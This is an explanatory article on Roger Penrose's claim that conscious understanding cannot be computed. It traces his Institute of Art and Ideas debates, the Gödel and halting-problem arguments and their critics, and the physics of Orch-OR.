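# Roger Penrose at the Institute of Art and Ideas: why he says consciousness and understanding cannot be computed

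## Where has Penrose made this case, and who has opposed him?

Roger Penrose is an English mathematician and mathematical physicist, an emeritus professor at Oxford, who shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on black holes. He also argues that conscious understanding is not a computation, and that computers, including AI systems, therefore lack it. He set out the argument in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and has returned to it in talks, interviews and debates since.

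Several of those were for the Institute of Art and Ideas (IAI), a British organisation that publishes debates and talks online and runs HowTheLightGetsIn, a festival of philosophy, ideas and music in Hay-on-Wye and London. The festival began in 2008, and the University of Edinburgh's *Philosophy lecturer to appear alongside thrilling speaker line up* quotes its aim as "to get philosophy out of the academy and into people's lives". A typical debate has about three speakers and a host on stage. The IAI films it and may later release extracts under new titles, so a clip can come out six months after the debate took place.

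### What a computer cannot work out

An algorithm, such as long multiplication, is a finite list of instructions exact enough to follow without any judgement. In 1936 Alan Turing described an idealised machine meant to capture everything that algorithms can do. A Turing machine has an endless tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the machine's internal state and the symbol under the head select a rule, which determines what the head writes, which way it moves and what state the machine enters next. There is no limit on how long the machine can run.

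Something is computable if some Turing machine can work it out. An ordinary computer with enough memory can compute exactly the same things. Quantum computers solve some problems faster, but a Turing machine could eventually solve any problem they can.

There are definite questions that none of these machines can answer. The standard example is the halting problem, where the task is to write one program that takes the text of any other program, along with its input, and always correctly outputs whether that program will stop or run for ever. Running the program gives you an answer only if it stops, and a program that is still going after a year might stop tomorrow.

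No such program can exist. If someone had written one, H, they could use it to write a second program, D, which takes a program's text and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. D then runs for ever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs for ever". When D is given its own text, whatever H outputs about D is wrong, so H cannot exist.

The proof rules out a single method that covers every program, but particular cases can be easy. For example, a program that searches for two even numbers whose sum is odd will never stop, and anyone who has seen why two even numbers always add up to an even one knows this without running it. Penrose uses the same fact about even numbers as an example of a truth about infinitely many things that a person can establish in a couple of steps. A computer can check that proof too, so the example alone doesn't show that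 understanding can't be computed. For that, he needs an argument that no program could match human understanding as a whole.

### The case in three steps

Penrose argues that human understanding is not computable, based on Gödel's theorem, the 1931 result that any consistent, mechanically specified system containing basic arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truth unproved. Since brains obey physical law, he reasons, some physical process must also be non-computable, and he looks for it in an unknown part of quantum theory. He concludes that computers, which only compute, have no understanding and so no real intelligence.

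Summaries of the opening claim often make it stronger than it needs to be. *Roger Penrose AI skepticism* (2021), a blog post by someone who had heard him speak, says Penrose believes that people can compute non-computable functions. Taken literally, that could mean that people can solve the halting problem for every program they are given, which nobody can do. In his longest interview for the IAI, Penrose makes the more modest claim that no set of rules a computer could run covers all the ways people come to see that mathematical statements are true. If that is right, it would be enough for his purposes.

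Penrose argues against computationalism, the view that the mind's workings are computations and that a suitable computer could therefore have a mind. In *AI, Consciousness, Computation, and Physical Law*, an abstract for a talk at a 2019 Oxford conference, he describes a common scientific view that computation could in principle simulate the actions of a human brain, and that computers may soon exceed anyone's mental capabilities. He took his examples against this view from chess and mathematics.

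### The early debates

More than half of Penrose's sessions for the IAI are about physics, from black holes and dark matter to string theory and the multiverse. In September 2025, his speaker page, the Institute of Art and Ideas' *Roger Penrose*, listed 22 sessions. Others covered consciousness, creativity and the nature of mathematics, and only one focused on AI. The earliest dated session is a 2010 festival debate with Bonnie Greer and Andrew Copson, "Awake in the Universe", about the role of art and creativity in making people alive.

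In "Secrets of the Mind", a filmed discussion chaired by the novelist Joanna Kavenna, Penrose, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey and the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist discussed whether science can explain consciousness. The film was online by 10 September 2014, when Schwenkler's philosophy blog post *Can science explain consciousness?* (2014) linked to it. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) reposted it ten days later in *Secrets of the Mind* (2014), which lists its running time as 34 minutes.

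The only session in that list about AI is "March of the Machines", which is undated. Penrose spoke alongside the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt and the novelist Warren Ellis; Gabrielle Walker hosted, and the magazine *Wired* sponsored the event. The distributor's description, TVF International's *March of the Machines*, lists three views for the panel to consider: intelligent machines might be the gravest threat to mankind, as some leading scientists had warned; a mind free of human prejudice might make a better world; or all talk of artificial intelligence might be "a deluded fantasy". The last is closest to what Penrose argues elsewhere, but the wording is the organisers' and is not evidence of what he told Shadbolt. It also treats whether machines can understand and whether they are dangerous as one question, while Penrose's argument separates them. A machine without any understanding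 could still be dangerous, as a badly designed dam is, so someone who accepts Penrose's whole argument can still think AI a serious threat.

McGilchrist appeared again in "Being Conscious", also undated, with the philosopher Steve Fuller and Hilary Lawson, the philosopher who founded the IAI. They discussed the science and philosophy of consciousness in general. Anghami has a podcast version in more than one part, titled *What is consciousness?*

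The written record of these three debates gives only the question and the speakers' names for each. It shows who shared a stage with Penrose, but not who disagreed with him about computation. A psychiatrist and a psychologist can disagree with a physicist about consciousness without either believing that the mind is a program.

### The solo interview

Penrose speaks at length in the Institute of Art and Ideas (IAI) interview *Roger Penrose on quantum mechanics and consciousness*, which has a full transcript. It is also undated. The upload list next to the IAI's *What should we do about AI?* includes two short Penrose clips from spring 2024 whose titles match phrases in the interview, so the IAI had probably filmed it by then. One clip, "Quantum mechanics is incomplete", is from 22 March 2024.

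Penrose starts with his time as a graduate student in pure mathematics at Cambridge. Three years seemed a long time for a doctorate, so he went to lectures unrelated to his research: Hermann Bondi's on general relativity, Paul Dirac's, and a course in mathematical logic by a man named Steen. From Steen he learned what a Turing machine is and what Gödel had proved. Gödel's result had bothered him because it seemed to mean that some things in mathematics could not be proved. Steen showed him that anyone who trusts a set of rules to yield only truths can, because of that trust, recognise a further truth that the rules cannot prove. Penrose was astonished, and concluded that "our understanding transcends any kind of rules".

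He then moves from understanding to consciousness in a few sentences. He reasons that nobody would say something understands a thing it is not even aware of, so understanding requires awareness. He does not define understanding ("I don't know what it is"), and he grants that his argument does not cover much of conscious life, such as what it is like to see blue. Some people have complained to him that this makes his case very narrow. He agrees, but replies that one clear case of something beyond computation is enough. He adds that the ability in question belongs to understanding in general, not just to mathematicians, which he thinks matters for how it could have evolved.

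The awareness step deserves more suspicion than the interviewer gives it. Penrose supports it only by appealing to how people normally use the word "understand". Someone who uses the word for an ability, such as being able to prove, explain and correct one's mistakes, can accept everything he takes from Steen's lectures and still ask why that ability requires awareness.

The rest of his argument proceeds by elimination. Penrose calls himself a physicalist and holds that the same laws apply inside the head as outside it, with nothing extra added in the brain. So he went through the laws he knew, looking for something that a computer could not reproduce. He did not find it in Newton's mechanics, Maxwell's electrodynamics or Einstein's general relativity, whose spiralling black holes physicists now simulate in great detail. He notes one loophole, which is that all these theories use real numbers,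 with their endless decimals, while a computer works with approximations to them. Penrose thinks the approximations can be made as close as anyone likes and does not pursue the loophole, though he is willing to look at attempts to use it.

A computer can also run Schrödinger's equation, which governs how a quantum state changes over time. But when the equation is applied to a system together with the device that measures it, it yields a combination of all the possible results, whereas a real measurement gives one. The equation doesn't account for this jump to a single result, called the collapse of the wave function, and that is the only gap Penrose found. He thinks collapse is a real physical event connected with gravity. He rejects the old idea that a conscious observer causes it and proposes roughly the reverse, that consciousness depends on collapse. He had no idea where in the brain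 this might happen until Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist in Arizona, wrote to him about microtubules, the protein tubes inside cells. That letter led to their joint theory, Orch-OR.

Penrose's argument by elimination depends on his claim that understanding cannot be computed. If understanding is computable, there is no gap in physics for the brain to exploit. Penrose is also careful about what he found. He says collapse may involve something "that you couldn't maybe put on a computer", and in the interview he gives no law of collapse that would show whether the process is computable.

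Penrose never mentions AI in the interview, so listeners have to draw the conclusion about machines themselves, though it follows readily enough from what he says about rules and awareness. The interviewer raises no objections, so the IAI's fullest record of his argument includes no opposing view.

### London 2024: Harris, Scott, Žižek and Hossenfelder

Penrose's best-documented disagreement with other speakers is on a related topic, whether a single self lies behind each person's experiences. He discussed it with the philosopher Sam Harris and the neuroscientist Sophie Scott in "The Divided Self", hosted by Jack Symes at the London festival in 2024. The Institute of Art and Ideas' *Penrose vs Harris vs Scott* reviews the exchange. Harris argued that the self, the feeling of being a subject who has experiences but is separate from them, is an illusion. He said that no place in the brain houses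 an ego and that people who look for one in their own experience fail to find it. Penrose tied the self closely to consciousness, and perhaps to memory. He saw the issue as one of continuity, with consciousness forming a chain from early childhood to death.

The speakers also discussed surgery that cuts the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres joining the two halves of the brain, to stop epileptic seizures. Harris pointed out that it could leave one person with two separate fields of experience, and that such a patient might try to embrace a spouse with one hand and strangle them with the other. This is a problem for the idea of a chain with only one strand. Scott wanted a definition of "self" before going further, since Harris and Penrose seemed to mean different things by it.

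None of this bears directly on computation. Penrose's case depends on awareness, which Harris accepts. Harris starts from experience and doubts that there is a self who has it. Someone could agree with Harris on every point and still think that understanding is non-computable, or agree with Penrose about the self and still be a computationalist.

The debate "Quantum and the unknowable universe" came closer to the physical part of Penrose's case. HowTheLightGetsIn's programme entry, *Quantum and the Unknowable Universe*, lists it for 4pm on Saturday 21 September, and the London 2024 edition of the festival's *Debates* also includes it. Penrose met the Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek and the theoretical physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, and Güneş Taylor hosted. They were to debate whether quantum mechanics has made the universe unknowable, or whether Einstein was right to hope for a theory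 that describes the world independently of any observer.

An extract from Penrose's debate with Slavoj Žižek went online on 15 March 2025. The timings in the Institute of Art and Ideas' *Roger Penrose vs Slavoj Žižek* show Penrose on consciousness for about three and a half minutes, Žižek on it for two, and then a passage on the problem of observation. Their separate interviews give a better basis for comparing their views. In his solo interview, Penrose calls quantum mechanics incomplete because it has no account of collapse, and he expects better physics to supply one. In the Institute of Art and Ideas' *Žižek*, an interview published before the debate, Žižek argued that reality itself is incomplete. If Žižek is right, the mechanism Penrose is looking for may not exist. But their dispute is about what collapse is, and it doesn't support the view that consciousness can be computed, since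 an incomplete reality is no easier to run on a computer than an incomplete theory.

In the same month, the IAI released material from other people on both sides of the argument. It published Hameroff's full interview, "Why consciousness must be quantum mechanical", on 6 March 2025 and a clip of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, "There is only one fundamental difference between humans and computers", the next day. Aaronson has long criticised Penrose on this subject, but none of the sessions on Penrose's speaker page includes both men.

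### 2025: the debate on whether the mind is computational

At Hay in spring 2025, the HowTheLightGetsIn festival billed Penrose only for debates on physics. Its programme, *Debates* (2025), lists him for "The Age of the Universe" and, with David Albert, Jacob Barandes and Alyssa Ney, for "The Collapse of the Wave Function". It does not list him for "AI and the Mysteries of Reality" or "Consciousness in the Clouds".

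The session most directly about his claim, "Cracking the code for thought", took place that autumn. HowTheLightGetsIn's *Debates* lists it among those held at London 2025, a weekend that began on Saturday 20 September according to the Institute of Art and Ideas' *HowTheLightGetsIn London 2025* (2025). Penrose's fellow panellists were two physicists, Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Sabrina Gonzalez Pasterski. HowTheLightGetsIn's *Speakers* lists all three, with Tegmark by video link.

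The question at HowTheLightGetsIn's *Cracking the code for thought* was whether it is a mistake to see the brain as computational. The programme text gives several reasons to think it is. Transistors form simple logic gates that perform identically every time, whereas a neuron has thousands of inputs and an output that depends on its past activity and present state. A computer breaks if you take out its processor, but people can survive with one hemisphere of the brain.

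These differences are real, but they have almost nothing to do with computability. A Turing machine's next move also depends on its present state, which carries the effects of everything it did before. Thousands of inputs make a neuron laborious to simulate, but a Turing machine has unlimited time. Engineers also build large computer systems to keep running when individual processors fail. The contrasts show that brains and laptops are built differently, which no computationalist denies. Penrose's claim is far stronger, and by his own reasoning in the solo interview, the programme's examples could not establish it, because ordinary biology runs on physics that he thinks a computer can reproduce.

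Tegmark is the clearest opponent on record among those who have appeared with Penrose at the IAI. He rejects Penrose's mechanism because he calculated that quantum effects in microtubules would break down almost at once. Nautilus' *Roger Penrose on why consciousness does not compute* calls this the most damning critique of the theory. Tegmark separately rejects Penrose's conclusion about machines, arguing in *Life 3.0* (2017) that intelligence and consciousness depend on how a system processes information, whatever the system is made of.

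It is harder to establish how the two men dealt with each other in September 2025, because the IAI kept the full debate for subscribers and people on a free trial. It also put out an extract titled "Could ChatGPT be conscious?", whose description survives in a Lifeboat Foundation repost, *Could ChatGPT be conscious?*. The description lists the topics as consciousness, quantum physics and the possibility of a sentient, superintelligent AI, and contains no quotations from the debate. In the festival programme, the IAI had stated that brains enable consciousness "while computers do not" and asked whether computers were "dumb machines". For the extract, it softened this text by dropping the first phrase and using "limited" in place of "dumb".

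Some other videos from the Institute of Art and Ideas (IAI) look like debates on AI but are not. *What's next for AI?* runs for 32 minutes and names Penrose alongside the philosophers David Chalmers and Susan Schneider and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson. It is a compilation edited from separate recordings, and Penrose's speaker page lists no session with that panel. Viewers should therefore not take Penrose's and Chalmers's remarks as replies to each other, even if one appears right after the other.

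Penrose was scheduled to appear again at HowTheLightGetsIn in London in September 2026. *Roger Penrose*, his page on the festival's site that summer, described him as famous for arguing that quantum mechanics is essential to solving the mysteries of consciousness. His session, *Cosmic Inflation and Cosmic Fantasy*, was about cosmology instead. He was to debate the first microseconds of the universe with the physicists Priya Natarajan and Neil Turok on the morning of Sunday 20 September.

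## Does Gödel's theorem show that understanding is not computation?

Penrose's claim that no computer could reproduce human understanding rests on a theorem about formal systems. A formal system is a set of axioms together with rules for deriving further statements from them, all exact enough for a computer to check whether a supposed proof follows the rules. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that if such a system is consistent and contains a modest amount of arithmetic, there is a sentence of arithmetic that it can neither prove nor disprove. (His own proof needed an assumption slightly stronger than consistency, which J. Barkley Rosser removed in 1936.)

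Gödel also showed how to build such a sentence from the system's rules. For a system F, the Gödel sentence G(F) amounts to the claim that F does not prove G(F). If F is consistent, it doesn't prove G(F), so the claim is true. His second theorem, from the same paper, is that a consistent F cannot prove the sentence expressing its own consistency. Penrose usually means this second sentence when he writes G(F). In both cases, a different system can prove the sentence that F cannot. For example, if we add G(F) to F as an axiom, the larger system proves G(F) in one line, though it has a Gödel sentence of its own.

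### From the theorem to mathematicians

In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose works with computations instead of sentences, adapting the proof that no program can solve the halting problem. He numbers all the computations that take a single whole number as input, and writes C_q(n) for computation number q acting on n. For example, one of them searches for a whole number that is not the sum of n squares. It halts at 7 when n is 3, but never halts when n is 4, because every whole number is the sum of four squares, as Lagrange proved.

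Now suppose that a procedure, A, combines every method mathematicians have for establishing that a computation never halts. Given q and n, A halts only when it has established that C_q(n) never halts. If it can't establish this, it runs for ever. Suppose also that A is sound, so it never halts by mistake. The argument then goes as follows:

1. If A(q,n) halts, then C_q(n) never halts, because A is sound.
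2. Let q equal n. If A(n,n) halts, then C_n(n) never halts.
3. A(n,n) depends only on the number n, so it is one of the computations on the list. Call its number k, so that A(n,n) is the same computation as C_k(n).
4. Let n equal k. Now A(k,k) is the same computation as C_k(k), so if C_k(k) halts, then C_k(k) never halts.
5. Therefore C_k(k) never halts. Since A(k,k) is the same computation, it never halts either, and A never establishes this fact.

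Anyone who knows that A is sound can follow these steps and learn that C_k(k) never halts, so A does not contain all of that person's methods. Penrose concludes that mathematicians are "not using a knowably sound algorithm" to find out what is true.

Hardly anyone disputes that conclusion. Drew McDermott (1995), in *[STAR] Penrose is Wrong*, accepted it but called it harmless to AI research. He argued that mathematicians make mistakes, so nobody should suppose that they use a sound algorithm, and the conclusion doesn't rule out algorithms that are as good and as fallible as they are. It also doesn't rule out a sound algorithm that nobody can tell is sound. Penrose has to rule out both to show that understanding is not computable. Replying to nine critics in the journal *Psyche*, Penrose (1996) granted that escapes of this kind are "logical possibilities" and asked whether they are plausible.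 So even on his own account, the theorem doesn't settle the matter without further argument.

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas had published a bolder version in 1961. He argued that for any machine proposed as a model of the mind, a person can construct the machine's Gödel sentence and see that it is true, so no machine is an adequate model. This assumes that the person can tell whether the machine is consistent. Gödel himself drew a more cautious conclusion, that either no machine can match the mind or there are mathematical sentences that nobody could ever prove or disprove. Peter Koellner (2018) starts from this conclusion in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*.

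### Goodstein's theorem

Penrose likes to illustrate the argument with a theorem that Reuben Goodstein published in 1944. It concerns sequences that start with any whole number, written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. The first step replaces every 2 with a 3, then subtracts 1. The second step writes the result using powers of 3, replaces every 3 with a 4, and subtracts 1 again. The sequence continues in this way, with the base rising by one at each step.

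If the sequence starts at 3, which is 2 + 1, the first step changes the 2 to a 3 and subtracts 1, which gives 3 again. The next step changes that 3 to a 4 and subtracts 1, which also gives 3. The number is now smaller than the base, so there is nothing left to replace and each later step only subtracts 1. The full sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0.

If the sequence starts from 4, which is 2², the next term is 3³ − 1, or 26. In powers of 3, 26 is 2×3² + 2×3 + 2, so the term after that is 2×4² + 2×4 + 2 − 1, or 41, and the next is 60. The sequence keeps growing for so long that the number of steps it takes to reach 0 has more than 121 million digits. Yet Goodstein proved that every such sequence reaches 0, whatever number it starts from.

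His proof uses infinite numbers called ordinals. It replaces the base in each term with ω, the smallest infinite ordinal, so 4 becomes ω^ω, 26 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, 41 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1, and 60 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2. Changing the base doesn't affect these ordinals, and subtracting 1 always lowers them. Ordinals can't keep decreasing forever, so the sequence has to end, and it can only end at 0.

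In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, cannot prove Goodstein's theorem. It can prove that the Goodstein sequence from any particular starting number reaches 0, but not that all of them do. Penrose (2012), in *Foreword to A Computable Universe*, points out that people can readily see that the theorem is true. But the theorem can be proved from the standard axioms of set theory, and a computer can check the proof. The example shows that people aren't limited to Peano arithmetic, but computationalists don't need to claim that they are. No single theorem could show that people can understand something no algorithm can prove, because any truth can serve as an axiom in some formal system.

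### Can we tell that our own reasoning is sound?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already raised the main objection in 1960. Given a machine T, a person can prove that if T is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. T can prove that too. But T can't prove that it is consistent, and if T is very complicated, the person probably can't either. Paul Benacerraf, another philosopher, argued in 1967 that Lucas could show at most that if he was a machine, he could not find out which one.

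Penrose replies in *Shadows of the Mind* that any formal system consists of axioms and rules. He argues that if the system captures how mathematicians reason, they must be able to see that each axiom is true and each rule valid, since they would hardly rely on rules they found dubious. They could therefore see that the whole system is sound.

David Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found Penrose's reply one of the least convincing parts of the book. The program might be a simulation of an entire brain that takes in a statement and outputs "yes" or "no". Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules that give the same results, but these may be as complicated as the brain itself, and nobody could see that they were valid by looking at them. The reply works for the kind of system found in logic textbooks, but computationalists have no reason to think the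 brain is that kind of system.

In *Can computers become conscious?*, his notes from a 2016 panel with Penrose, Scott Aaronson doubts that people can simply see which formal systems are consistent. He is very confident that Peano arithmetic is consistent and thinks standard set theory probably is, but he has no idea whether set theory would still be consistent with one especially strong axiom about infinite sets added. He makes these judgements by trial and error and could be wrong, and Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out a computer program using the same process.

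Penrose would say that this misses the point he took from Steen's lectures, that trusting F means trusting G(F) too. That inference is correct, but a programmer could also write a program that accepts G(F) whenever it accepts F. The program would have its own blind spot, and Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out that people have one too.

### Mistakes, complexity and natural selection

In his 2012 foreword, Penrose answers three objections: that mathematicians make mistakes, that the algorithm might be too complicated for anyone to work out its Gödel sentence, and that nobody knows what the algorithm is.

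Turing had already answered the argument from Gödel in 1950 by appealing to human error. He said there is no reason to expect a machine to be infallible when people aren't. McDermott gives the example of Alfred Kempe, whose 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map contained a mistake that was not found until 1890. Penrose replies that such errors can be corrected. His argument concerns the ideal that mathematicians measure their work against, and he warns that if mathematics were fundamentally unsound, most of science would collapse with it.

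He also asks how mathematicians could strive for an ideal that is not computable if they were computers themselves. A fairly simple program can do this. Given any computation, it first answers "never halts", then runs the computation and changes its answer to "halts" if the computation halts. It corrects every mistake and so settles on the truth in each case, even though no program can solve the halting problem. But it can't tell which of its current answers are final, just as mathematicians in the 1880s couldn't tell whether their acceptance of Kempe's proof was final.

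On complexity, Penrose says that size doesn't matter in principle. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes covers numbers too large to write down in the observable universe. But the proof works because the same short argument applies to every number, and nobody has a short argument that would show a program the size of a brain to be sound.

Penrose takes more seriously the objection that we might be using an algorithm we don't know, and notes that Gödel himself had this reservation. He answers that natural selection would not have produced such an algorithm. It would have to be sophisticated enough to establish results like Goodstein's theorem, which were of no use to our remote ancestors. But a general capacity for understanding would have been very useful to them. According to Aaronson, Penrose suggested in his 2016 talk that he could drop the argument from Gödel and rely on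 this one instead.

Aaronson answered that arguments about what could not have evolved have a poor track record in biology. Penrose may well be right that mathematical ability is a by-product of a more general ability, but a more direct objection is that this general ability could itself be an algorithm for learning and reasoning. He would need Gödel's theorem again to show that it isn't.

Another part of Penrose's reply to the possibility of an unknown algorithm concerns AI. Engineers might use artificial neural networks and simulated evolution to produce robot mathematicians that nobody understands. Penrose argues that the engineers would still know the procedures they had used, and that those procedures would determine a formal system for the robots' mathematics. He may be right, but knowing how the robots were made would not show that everything they asserted was true.

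### "I am F"

In 1996 Penrose complained that, apart from Chalmers, his critics had overlooked the central new argument of *Shadows of the Mind*. In it, he supposes that some formal system F contains every method of proof that people could in principle use, and tries to derive a contradiction. He shortens this supposition to "I am F". The argument doesn't require anyone to inspect a formal system and see that it is sound.

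If I am F, then F must be sound, because genuine methods of proof are sound. Let F′ be F with "I am F" added as an assumption. Adding a truth to a sound system leaves it sound, so F′ is sound. Its Gödel sentence G(F′) is therefore true, and F′ cannot prove it. But I have just shown that G(F′) is true using only my own methods and the assumption that I am F. F′ contains exactly those, so it should be able to prove G(F′) as well. This is a contradiction, so I am not F, and the same argument applies to any other formal system.

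Chalmers thought this argument much more interesting than the earlier one and found no quick refutation. But he came to believe that Penrose had traced the contradiction to the wrong assumption. With help from Daryl McCullough, another commentator, he showed that being certain of your own consistency is enough to cause a contradiction, whether or not you are F.

Chalmers considers a reasoner who knows basic arithmetic, draws simple logical consequences, can tell what it believes, and is certain that its beliefs are consistent. Gödel's technique lets us construct a sentence S that is true exactly when the reasoner does not believe S. If the reasoner believed S, it would believe that it believed S, but it would also deduce from S that it did not, so its beliefs would be inconsistent. The reasoner can work this out, and since it is certain that it is consistent, it concludes that it does not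 believe S. But then S is true, so the reasoner comes to believe S after all, and its beliefs are inconsistent. Chalmers never assumes that the reasoner is a computer. He concludes that we should give up the claim to know that we are sound, and then Penrose's contradiction no longer counts against computationalism.

Penrose replied that self-trust causes trouble only when it covers every kind of statement, much as talk of "the set of all sets" does. He restricts his argument to claims that a particular computation never halts. To show that the restriction helps, he describes a reasoner that asserts every true claim of this kind and no false ones. The reasoner can privately believe that its assertions are always true, because it never has to assert the paradoxical sentence about its own beliefs, which is not a claim about a computation.

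That example shows that self-trust needn't be contradictory, but the reasoner in it is not computable, as Penrose says himself. For a computer program, "this program never asserts S" *is* a claim that a computation never halts, so a program that knows its own code runs into the contradiction again. Penrose takes this to show that people, who do trust their methods, are not programs. From the same contradiction, a computationalist can just as well conclude that people aren't entitled to be certain that their methods are sound.

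McDermott would not even accept that F must be sound if I am F. A computer can follow its rules perfectly and still output falsehoods. For example, a program could answer every statement P with "P and not-P". If someone showed McDermott a program and said it completely described his mind, he would have no reason to think its conclusions were always correct. Penrose avoids this objection by defining F as the ideal methods of proof, not as whatever goes on in one mathematician's head. But then his conclusion is about the ideal, and brains might be computers that fall short of it.

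### What logicians make of it now

Logicians have since tried to put the "I am F" argument on a firmer footing. The argument applies the notions of truth and provability to sentences that themselves contain those notions, which easily leads to paradox. Koellner constructed a formal system called DTK that can handle such sentences. Gödel's either-or is provable in DTK, but Penrose's argument that the mind is not a machine fails there.

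Some people still defend Penrose's conclusion. In *Non-computability of Human Intelligence*, Yasha Savelyev (2018) replaces the Gödel sentences with a construction that uses only Turing machines. He proves that at least one human being cannot be both computable and, in a limited sense, sound. His soundness assumption is weaker than Penrose's, but a computationalist can still reject it.

Most logicians and philosophers who have studied the argument think it fails, though they don't all object to the same part. A core objection, according to *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning (2025)*, is that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound. The logician Martin Davis, who believed that brains are subject to Gödel's theorem just as machines are, rejected Penrose's claims on technical grounds, as the survey *Martin Davis (2025)* recounts. But rejecting the argument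 doesn't commit anyone to computationalism. Penrose describes the logician Solomon Feferman as having a non-computational standpoint of his own, yet Feferman thought that much of Penrose's effort on the Gödel argument might be wasted. Feferman also corrected several technical slips in *Shadows of the Mind*. Penrose accepted the corrections but maintained that his main arguments survived.

The most recent formal challenge is Sergei Artemov's *Provability of Consistency* (November 2026). He argues that Peano arithmetic can prove its own consistency in the sense that the mathematician David Hilbert originally had in mind. Logicians normally express consistency as a single sentence stating that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1, and Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove this sentence. Artemov instead uses a computable function that takes any particular number and produces a proof,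 in Peano arithmetic, that the number does not encode a proof of 0 = 1. Peano arithmetic can also prove that the function always works. He says that this dismantles the Lucas–Penrose argument.

Artemov's result undermines a common summary of the argument, in which people can see that a formal system is consistent but the system cannot prove it. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence? (2025)* presents the argument in roughly those terms. However, Artemov accepts Gödel's theorems, and Peano arithmetic still cannot prove the single sentence expressing its consistency. Penrose's halting argument also concerns a single claim, that C_k(k) never halts, so Artemov's result does not affect it. The weak point is still the assumption that mathematicians could know that the algorithm behind their reasoning was sound.

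## How could a brain do what no computer can?

If Penrose is right that no computer could reproduce human understanding, some physical process in the brain must be impossible to compute. In his solo interview, he said the collapse of the wave function is the only place in known physics where he thinks such a process could occur.

### Superposition and collapse

A quantum object can be in a superposition, a state that combines several possibilities, such as being here and being there. When physicists bring the two parts of a superposition back together, they interfere like overlapping ripples. An object that had been in only one of the places, even an unknown one, would not produce that pattern. Experimenters have put rubidium atoms into superpositions about half a metre wide, as Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021) mention in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*.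 Nobody has ever seen an everyday object, such as a cup, in two places at once.

But Schrödinger's equation has no size limit, so when a detector measures an atom in a superposition, the equation puts the detector into a superposition too. Experimenters see only a single reading, so textbooks add a second rule, that a measurement makes the state jump at random to one of the possible results, with probabilities given by the wave function. Textbooks don't make clear what counts as a measurement or why measurements should have their own rule, a gap physicists call the measurement problem.

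Some physicists think nothing is missing from quantum theory. In Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation, the superposition spreads to the observer, and a different version of the observer sees each result. In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, Tegmark (1999) relies on Everett's view and sees no experimental evidence that the equation needs changing. If that view is right, collapse never happens, so it cannot be the noncomputable process Penrose needs.

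Penrose calls his own proposal, that gravity causes collapse, objective reduction (OR). In general relativity, mass curves spacetime. An object in a superposition of two places therefore produces a superposition of two differently curved spacetimes, and there is no exact way to match up the points or the passage of time in one with those in the other. Penrose argues that this makes the superposition unstable, so that it decays into one of its alternatives, much as a radioactive nucleus decays. He estimates how long this takes with the formula

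τ ≈ ħ/E_G

Here τ is the average time before collapse, and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. For a solid object in two places, E_G is the energy needed to move two copies of the object from the same position to those two places against their gravitational attraction. A heavier object has a larger E_G and collapses sooner.

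A collapse after 25 milliseconds requires an E_G of 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ divided by 0.025, or about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules. A photon of visible light carries about a hundred trillion times as much energy.

### What Hameroff added

The microtubules that Hameroff suggested to Penrose are hollow, measure about 25 nanometres across and help cells keep their shape. Their walls are made of 13 columns of a protein called tubulin. Tubulin's basic unit is a pair of joined molecules, 8 nanometres long, which can switch between slightly different shapes. In Orch-OR, a unit can also be in a superposition of two shapes.

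As an anaesthesiologist, Hameroff was interested in how gases with very different chemistry can all remove consciousness. The more readily a gas dissolves in oil, the less of it a patient needs. According to Orch-OR, as set out in *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction*, the gases settle in oily pockets inside tubulin and damp the quantum effects there. But tubulin is only one of many possible targets for anaesthetics. Isoflurane, for example, also strengthens the inhibitory signals that neurons receive through GABA receptors.

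Objective reduction would happen everywhere, in rocks as well as brains, so Penrose and Hameroff have to explain what is special about the collapses in neurons. Most superpositions quickly become entangled with their surroundings and collapse with random results. Penrose and Hameroff propose that in a neuron, proteins and incoming signals organise ("orchestrate") a superposition of many tubulins, which stays isolated until it collapses by itself. The collapse would leave the tubulins in definite shapes, which would influence when the neuron fires.

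Each orchestrated collapse is also supposed to be a moment of conscious experience. Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, compare these moments to the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's "occasions of experience", the elementary events he thought made up the world. Penrose and Hameroff suppose that the ingredients of experience belong to the geometry of spacetime, and that a collapse gives the brain access to them. But nobody has provided a rule for working out which collapse would feel like seeing red, as Ma and Wang point out. The theory assumes that collapse and experience occur together but does not explain why.

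Penrose and Hameroff originally chose 25 milliseconds to match brain waves of 40 cycles per second, which they took to be the best sign of consciousness in the brain's electrical activity. A rough calculation gives the amount of tubulin required. If a carbon nucleus is in two places about one nuclear radius apart, its E_G is roughly Gm²/r, or about 10⁻⁴⁷ joules, where G is the gravitational constant, m is the mass of the nucleus (2 × 10⁻²⁶ kilograms) and r is its radius (2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres). A tubulin unit has the mass of about 9,000 carbon nuclei and so contributes about 10⁻⁴³ joules. Reaching 4 × 10⁻³³ joules therefore takes tens of billions of units. Penrose and Hameroff's own figure is 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins in around 20,000 neurons, as the philosopher Kelvin McQueen (2023) reports in *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?*

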